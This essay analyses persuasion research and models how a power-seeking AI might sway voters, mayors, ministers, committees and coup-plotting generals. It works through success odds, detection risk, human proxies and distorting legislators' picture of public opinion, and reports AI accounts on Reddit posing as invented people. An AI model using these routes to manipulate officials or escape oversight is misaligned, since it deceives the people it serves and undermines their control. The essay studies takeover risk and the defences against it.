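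People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal facts about them had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without those facts (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22% higher than with the same human baseline, which was not statistically significant. Giving the facts to human debaters had no detectable effect.

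The study originally reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, with a *P* value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, attributes that value to a calculation error and changes it to 0.07, just above the conventional limit for significance. The estimated gain in odds from personalisation is still 49%, but the interval runs from −3% to 128%. With only 150 debates of each kind, the experiment is compatible with a large benefit or none.

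Larger experiments have mostly found small benefits or none. In two experiments in 2024 with about 3,700 Americans, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration or on teachers' freedom to express their views in class. A generic message and one tailored to the reader's traits and beliefs moved opinion by similar amounts, roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were big enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* also found no overall advantage for messages GPT-4 tailored to people's real attributes over its best generic message. The 2025 *Science* study found a benefit of less than half a point.

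Ben Tappin and colleagues had more success with a different method in a 2023 study of issue advertisements. They tested messages on some people, used machine learning to find which messages suited which groups, and then showed other people the best match. This beat their alternative strategies by an estimated 70% or more when all the messages concerned the same policy, though the advantage appeared mainly for one of two issues. Using more than one personal characteristic brought no detectable further gain. The method relies on data about how groups of people respond, so a campaign can use it on voters, but an AI can't collect that kind of data on a single mayor.

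Some studies of personality are more favourable to tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven experiments in which ChatGPT's tailored messages influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found consistent but small benefits from matching political advertisements to personality. It estimates that replacing a typical mismatched advertisement with a perfectly matched one would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. However, that estimate relies on people's ratings of how persuasive an advertisement was, and the gain would be smaller if the comparison were with the best generic message instead of a poorly matched one.

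These experiments used only a few traits, and Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain background information might matter more. A general's private grievance or a minister's sick child could be an example. No experiment has tested information like that, for ethical reasons.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and some may have confided in these invented people. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash.

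The AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. In an earlier test by OpenAI, raters had put GPT-4o's arguments for the same forum at around the 78th percentile. But posts were not randomly assigned to AI or human commenters. The human users chose which posts to answer, had no particular incentive to win and may have written only one casual comment. Success on the forum also means that the person who posted publicly acknowledged a change of mind, which may reflect politeness as well as lasting persuasion.

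The experiment provides little evidence that personalisation helps. For some replies, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their past posts. In the researchers' unpublished draft, these tailored replies succeeded about 18% of the time, compared with about 17% for generic ones. Inventing a suitable identity for the speaker may have helped more than knowing about the listener, but the design couldn't separate the effect of the false identities from that of the arguments.

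Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because an AI trying to take power wouldn't follow research ethics either. That is a fair point about the method, but it doesn't fix the comparison with humans. The people on this forum had also said they were open to changing their minds, which heads of state rarely say.

### Learning during the conversation

A persuader in conversation can try an argument, watch the reaction and try another, so it may not need to predict much. Suppose an AI has five arguments for the mayor, each with an independent 20% chance of working. If it can use only one and doesn't know which is best, it succeeds 20% of the time. If it can try all five, it succeeds 67% of the time. Knowing the mayor's reactions beforehand wouldn't improve on that, because there is a 33% chance that none of the arguments would work.

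This depends on failed attempts being harmless. The results change if each failed argument might lead the mayor to end the contact:

| Chance that a failed argument ends the contact | AI succeeds | Mayor ends the contact first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 0% |
| 10% | 58% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 66% |

An everyday assistant might be close to the first row, since a user who ignores a suggestion usually keeps using the product. An unknown caller who asks a general to hand over a weapons system may get no answer, and is otherwise probably in the last row.

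Evidence that chatbots make good use of feedback is limited. The *Science* study and Argyle and colleagues reached different conclusions about whether a conversation persuades better than a single message. Argyle and colleagues also tried a counselling technique called motivational interviewing, in which the chatbot drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds without offering arguments. This approach relied most on what the listener said, and was often the least effective. But these conversations lasted only six turns, and an assistant that talks with an official for a year could learn far more. It would also need honest reactions, which may be hard to get from politicians, who are used to sounding sympathetic to people they don't intend to help.

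### A leader's public record

A president leaves decades of speeches, votes, interviews and decisions, and people who worked in the same office write memoirs. No survey participant has a record like that, so an AI might be able to model a leader better than the poor results with digital twins suggest.

The kind of information seems to matter. Among 100 of their participants, Park and colleagues found that simulations based on interviews were more accurate than ones based on answers to surveys and games, even though the surveys and games were more like the questions being predicted. But more information of the same kind had diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 85% to 79% of the ceiling. Peng and colleagues likewise found that a summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full set of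 answers. A leader's hundredth speech may therefore add little, especially if an aide wrote it for an audience. Private messages might reveal more, and an AI might have them if it could hack or already served as the leader's assistant.

The AI would struggle to find out whether its model of the leader was accurate. A campaign can check its forecasts against thousands of voters and correct them, for example by halving GPT-4's estimates. But there is only one president at a time, and a decision such as whether to shut down a dangerous AI during a war may come up only once. The AI could practise on past decisions, but the outcomes of famous ones are in its training data, so it might be remembering them rather than predicting them. It could also practise on junior officials, but they face different pressures. And if the leader is like the quarter of Brazilian officials who didn't change their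 estimates, even an accurate model would mainly help the AI decide to try someone else.

Mistakes are also riskier with a leader than with a voter. A voter who gets a badly chosen message deletes it, and the campaign loses one vote at most. A minister who notices an attempt at manipulation can warn colleagues, order an investigation or have the system switched off. Suspicion alone may not protect people much, since Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that personality-matched political advertisements kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about them. But a minister, unlike the people in those studies, can also act against whoever sent the message.

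## Which kind of persuasion could bring an AI to power

Today's AI systems can't reliably win over an electorate or a particular minister, so most arguments about persuasion and AI takeover concern future systems. People disagree about how much more persuasive than a skilled human these systems could become, and whether they would succeed through manipulation or by offering people something they want.

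### Better than the best politicians

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, sorts persuaders into four tiers: the median human, the median professional, the best humans and the superhuman. In October 2026, Linch placed current AI between the first two. The experiments with debaters and canvassers point to a higher tier, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion has changed the world so far. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) adds that industries that depend on persuasion use language models about as much as other white-collar work does, and much less than software engineering. If AI already did most of a salesperson's job well, companies would presumably use it more.

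Linch still thinks that AI is reasonably likely to overtake the best human persuaders in the near future, and that manipulation is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. "Superhuman" here means substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics, or than the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, rather than capable of hypnosis or irresistible arguments. That standard is hard to apply because few politicians have risen to the top in more than one political system, so their talent is difficult to separate from luck. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives another reason for doubt, which is that evolution may already have made humans good at persuasion, since persuading others has long affected people's chances of having children.

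Linch defines persuasion broadly, including lies, misleading selections of true facts, appeals to emotion and attempts to change what people expect others to do, but excluding crude threats and simple payments. This makes it easier to believe that a takeover would involve persuasion, but harder to generalize from evidence about one kind, such as typed debates with strangers.

The order in which AI gains abilities also matters, because an AI that could already out-research and out-hack everyone would have less need to persuade anyone. Tadepalli quotes a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will come before AI can do all of AI research.

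### Offering people what they want

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. Any two people can make only so many useful deals with each other, so the most powerful persuaders arrange deals among many people. Binder compares these persuaders to market makers, traders who buy shares from anyone who wants to sell and keep a small margin when they resell them.

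His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The position carried little formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson considered all 203 committee seats open to trade and persuaded senators to swap them, so that more senators got the committees they wanted. He also found out who needed campaign money and who only needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted Johnson, but they knew he had arranged their favours.

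An AI could keep track of far more people than Johnson did and search through far more combinations. Binder calls this a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, because any manipulation would add to it. Some early evidence suggests that AI can negotiate. Burtell and Woodside describe Cicero, Meta's system for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances in private. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. But Diplomacy players know from the rules what their opponents want, while an AI would have to work to find out what a senator wants.

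The lower bound also depends on having something to trade. Johnson's office let him hand out committee seats. An AI without money or authority could offer good advice and perhaps introductions, but there may be no deal that would get a general to give up an army.

Small deals could still add up to something nobody wanted. Suppose an AI offers each of 100 officials a deal worth 5 units to that official, and each deal strengthens the AI in a way that leaves every official 0.1 units worse off. Whatever the others do, an official does 4.9 units better by accepting than by refusing. But if all 100 accept, each gains 5 units and loses 10. Binder likewise argues that a person who refuses loses the whole benefit and does almost nothing to stop the AI. The usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone, and laws on bribery and conflicts of interest already forbid some of these trades. Competition between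 AIs would also leave each with a smaller share, although Binder thinks small advantages might compound until one AI dominated.

This route falls somewhere between mass and targeted persuasion. A deal-maker needs individual decision-makers but no particular one, so it can move on when someone refuses. That avoids much of the difficulty of predicting a single person.

### Self-interest and chance

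The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a tool that people can and should control. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that skilled people are already close to the limit of possible performance on some tasks, because some error is due to chance and can't be removed ("irreducible error").

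*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that we can't tell whether such a limit is fundamental or applies only to humans. Human predictions of protein structure had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The essay lists the forecast about persuasion among those that events have proved wrong or soon will.

It is too early to say whether an AI could persuade people to act against their interests. In the Save the Children experiment, the AI got people to give about 15 pence more than professional canvassers did. This left donors slightly poorer, but people often choose to give to charity, so it hardly counts as acting against their interests. Nobody has tested whether an AI could talk an official into sacrificing a career or handing over real power. Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't rule out Binder's deals, which benefit everyone who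 accepts one.

The physicist Jeffrey Heninger wrote a series of essays for AI Impacts on a different limit, the effect of chaos on prediction. Heninger (2023) illustrates it with pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. If the uncertainty starts at the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is:

10⁻¹⁰ m × 5¹² ≈ 2.4 cm

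That is about the size of a disk, so nobody can say where the ball will go next. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only about four more bounces.

AI Impacts dismisses one kind of takeover story, in which an AI gets someone to speak in a slightly different tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends in its victory, on the grounds that no intelligence could foresee every link. AI Impacts also suggests studying the most effective brainwashing humans have managed as a rough guide to how persuasive any intelligence could become, but it had not done this research when it published the page.

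Chaos is less of an obstacle to a persuader who can keep adjusting its approach. AI Impacts notes that people can influence even the weather a little by seeding clouds, provided they adjust what they do every day. Good pinball players score mostly from the parts of the table where the ball is predictable. An AI could likewise focus on people whose interests are clear and on decisions that follow a routine. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity.

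Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and that the same pattern would appear if leaders were chosen for having more of those qualities but somewhat less intelligence. It also doubts that people helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence.

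### When public opinion changes a government

In a close election, a small change in opinion can decide who governs. Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by a combined 42,918 votes. If about 21,500 of his voters, suitably spread across the three states, had chosen Donald Trump instead, the Electoral College would have tied and the House of Representatives would have picked the president.

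About 11.7 million people voted in those states. A campaign that texted all of them and won over one in 3,900 would have gained about 3,000 votes. A chatbot that a third of them used regularly would have won over 39,000 people if it had moved its users by one percentage point. But the 39,000 figure assumes that the uncertain estimate for universal basic income would hold for a presidential vote.

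Winning by a few votes can have large consequences for policy. In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004), the economists David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler studied close races for the US House. On a 100-point scale of how liberal their votes in Congress were, Democrats who barely won scored nearly 50 points higher than Republicans who barely won. Stronger support for a party in a district had no detectable effect on how the district's representative voted. If that holds generally, shifting opinion by two points has very little effect on policy unless it changes who wins.

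An AI can't hold office, so to gain power through an election it would need a politician who depended on it or would do what it wanted. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* considers the use of human proxies as a reply to the idea of an "efficient market for power", in which rivals notice anyone gaining too much influence and push back. A proxy might draw less suspicion than an AI would, but could also turn against the AI after the election.

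Public opinion can also affect what governments do between elections. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the US government adopted each proposal within four years. When they analysed the views of typical citizens, the affluent and interest groups together, those of typical citizens had almost no independent effect. The government adopted about 45% of the proposals that four in five affluent people supported, but only 18% of those that one in five of them supported.

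Critics have questioned how often this difference matters. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed in about 90% of these cases. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's method is bad at detecting the influence of typical citizens, because those citizens' views track the views of the affluent so closely.

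The critics make it hard to say that ordinary opinion has no effect on policy. But their results don't show that changing opinion would change policy, because all of these studies are observational and politicians may have shaped the opinion themselves. Even proposals that 80% of the public supported succeeded only about 43% of the time, so a persuader who wanted to block a new law would start with an advantage over one who wanted to pass it.

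### When one leader matters

To measure how much a single leader matters, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth before and after 57 leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents (*Do Leaders Matter?*, 2005). The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so the comparison comes close to the ideal experiment, which would replace leaders at random.

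Economic growth changed by more than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimate that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, a large effect for one person. They found the effect in autocracies, where fewer institutions can stop a leader, but detected none in democracies.

A death replaces everything about a leader at once, whereas a persuader may change only one decision. Growth is also a crude measure of power, since the leader of a democracy might have little effect on the economy but a large effect on a war. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of government suggests that persuading one person gets an AI further where nobody else can block the decision. The same would apply to a company whose founder controls the board.

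nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. These are partly gut estimates, and they concern people who use obedient AIs. An AI that needed a powerful ally would face similar obstacles, though, which is a reason to expect it to want a president more than a chief executive.

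An AI might not have to argue with the president at all. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* rejects comparing the AI to a salesman. If an AI's advice is usually excellent, a leader benefits from trusting it, but might not notice the one piece of advice that served the AI.

A commenter on that post asks what an AI could convince people of that human advisers could not. Leaders have always taken bad advice from people with their own agendas. The commenter worries about leaders having to defer to AI advisers because events are moving too fast for humans to follow. That would be a larger change than AI making better arguments, because neither the leader nor a human adviser could check the advice.

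### Two votes out of six

Many important decisions belong to committees. Suppose a committee is deciding whether to let an AI run a power grid. The AI's supporters need two more votes, and six members are undecided. If the AI persuades each of them independently with probability *p*, its chance of getting at least two is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ − 6*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

The first subtraction removes the case in which the AI persuades nobody, and the second removes the cases in which it persuades exactly one person. Its chance of winning is 0.11 if *p* = 0.1 and 0.58 if *p* = 0.3. Tripling its persuasiveness makes it about five times as likely to win because it has to persuade at least two people. An invitation to a briefing changed policy for only 3.8% of Brazilian mayors, even with a trusted host. At that rate, the AI's chance of winning would be about 2%.

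The number of votes needed matters at least as much as the persuader's skill:

| Votes needed from six | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.07 |

Real committee members consult one another, copy colleagues they respect and pass on warnings, so their decisions aren't independent. The next table keeps the requirement at two votes and varies how the members affect one another.

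| How members behave | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| They decide independently | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| All six follow the same member | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| If one respected member agrees, each of the others has a 0.5 chance of agreeing | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Each has a 0.1 chance of noticing manipulation and turning everyone against it | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Each has a 0.3 chance of doing so | 0.02 | 0.10 |

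In the second row, the six members act as one person, so the AI's chance is *p*. Copying makes the AI more likely to persuade all six members, but also more likely to persuade none. Copying hurts the AI when it needs only two votes, because it no longer has six separate chances. If it needed four, copying would help, raising its chance at *p* = 0.3 from 0.07 to 0.30.

In the third row, persuading a respected colleague helps the AI more than persuading any other member. If the AI had a 0.3 chance of persuading that colleague and a 0.1 chance with everyone else, its overall chance would be 0.35, compared with 0.11 if there were six equally influential members and it had a 0.1 chance with each. Zelizer's finding that legislators influence the people they share offices with suggests that influence could realistically spread this way.

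Warnings between members make a persuader less likely to succeed. When members are quite likely to notice manipulation and tell one another, even a persuader with a 0.3 chance of convincing each person wins only one time in ten. A committee whose members tell each other who has approached them, and what that person said, is therefore much safer than six people who each rely on their own judgment.

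All these probabilities are invented, and an AI would have trouble estimating its own. It would also have to keep the votes it already had. If an opponent won over one of its supporters, the AI would need three more votes instead of two, which at *p* = 0.3 would more than halve its chance of success.

### What people expect of one another

Sometimes people's decisions depend so much on what others decide that their private opinions hardly matter. Linch gives the example of a general who becomes convinced that all the other generals support a coup. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) likewise treats coups as coordination problems, in which officers try to end up on the winning side.

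Suppose each of ten generals will support a coup only if at least five of the others will. If they all expect nobody to join, nobody does, but if they all expect everyone to join, everyone does, including those who would have preferred that the coup never started. Their opinion of the government is the same in both cases, and in both they expect to be on the winning side.

This is why changing expectations could be more powerful than changing minds. Near the tipping point, a small shift in belief may be enough to cause a large shift in behaviour. But expectations are also fragile, because people in this position have strong reasons to check with one another, and a credible public statement can reverse them. During the attempted coup in Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose it, and it soon collapsed. After the broadcast, officers who had been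 waiting to see which way things would go knew the king's position and knew that their colleagues knew it.

The same effect exists in elections and public campaigns, but it is weaker. Burtell and Woodside point out that people often misjudge how common a view is and tend to conform to those around them. Crowds of fake accounts could therefore change real opinions by making an idea look popular. The influence operations that AI companies have exposed tried something like this, but most reached few people.

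### Moving leaders through the public, and the public through leaders

The two routes to influence can also work in sequence. Suppose the tram mayor privately likes the project but won't sign while most voters oppose it. A campaign that raised support from 48% to 51% might get the signature without a referendum or anyone arguing with the mayor. If support had started at 30%, the same three-point gain would leave most voters opposed, and the mayor still wouldn't sign.

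Experimental evidence suggests that politicians respond to news about public opinion. Before a 2008 vote on tax rebates in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent randomly chosen state legislators the results of a poll in their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that these legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The poll had given them new information about voters whose opinions hadn't changed.

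An AI that wanted to influence a legislator might therefore gain as much from distorting the legislator's view of public opinion as from changing public opinion itself. A false view is hard to maintain, since legislators also have independent polls, party workers and election results. But Kennedy's overestimate of public feeling about Vietnam shows that such errors can last, at least for a while.

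Lenz found that partisans tend to adopt their leaders' positions, so an AI that persuaded one party leader might gain millions of supporters it could never have reached directly. It would probably gain opponents too, because a plan that had belonged to neither party would become associated with one. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that persuading the other party's supporters would then become much harder.

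How much an AI gains by combining public and private persuasion depends on whether it needs both to succeed or only one. Suppose it has a 0.3 chance of building enough public pressure and an independent 0.3 chance of persuading the minister. If it needs both, it succeeds 9% of the time. If either would be enough, it succeeds 51% of the time. A minister who already agrees and only fears the voters is close to the second case, because the AI doesn't have to persuade the minister.

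### Reach, prediction and resistance

The obstacles to mass and targeted persuasion are different:

| | Many people | A few decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Strangers mostly ignore messages, but a popular chatbot already has its users | Access is scarce, unless the person already consults the AI |
| Predictability | Tests and models can forecast average effects | The effect on one person is very uncertain, though conversation helps |
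| Persistence | Opinions fade, often within months | A signed decision can outlast the opinion behind it |
| Detection | Many people see the messages and can compare them | Few people see them, but each can raise the alarm |
| Opposition | Rival campaigns, strongest in general elections | Advisers, colleagues and institutions, strongest on major decisions |

The owner of a widely used assistant would have an advantage in persuading both the public and key decision-makers, because the same chatbot could talk to voters about their jobs and to ministers about their briefings. However, covert persuasion of this kind had very little effect on voters in the eight-week experiment.

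The effects of targeted persuasion seem to last longer, but one approval would rarely be enough. Taking power would probably require a series of decisions, such as granting an AI access, expanding that access and rejecting attempts to withdraw it. If the AI needed ten approvals and had an independent 90% chance of getting each, it would get all ten only about 35% of the time. A government can also reverse most decisions later. The gains from mass persuasion can be reversed too, since an election victory lasts only until the next election unless the winner removes the means of reversing it.

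The risk of detection is more of a trade-off between the two approaches. If one person in 100,000 exposes a manipulative message, a campaign that reaches a million people will almost certainly be exposed. If an AI instead approaches six officials, each with a one-in-ten chance of noticing, it has a 53% chance of going unnoticed. But being caught by a minister is much more dangerous for an AI than being caught by a voter.

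Persuasion has worked best where few people were organised against it, and opposition would probably grow as an AI came closer to power. Binder's deal-maker comes closest to avoiding that opposition, because each small trade may look too harmless to organise against.
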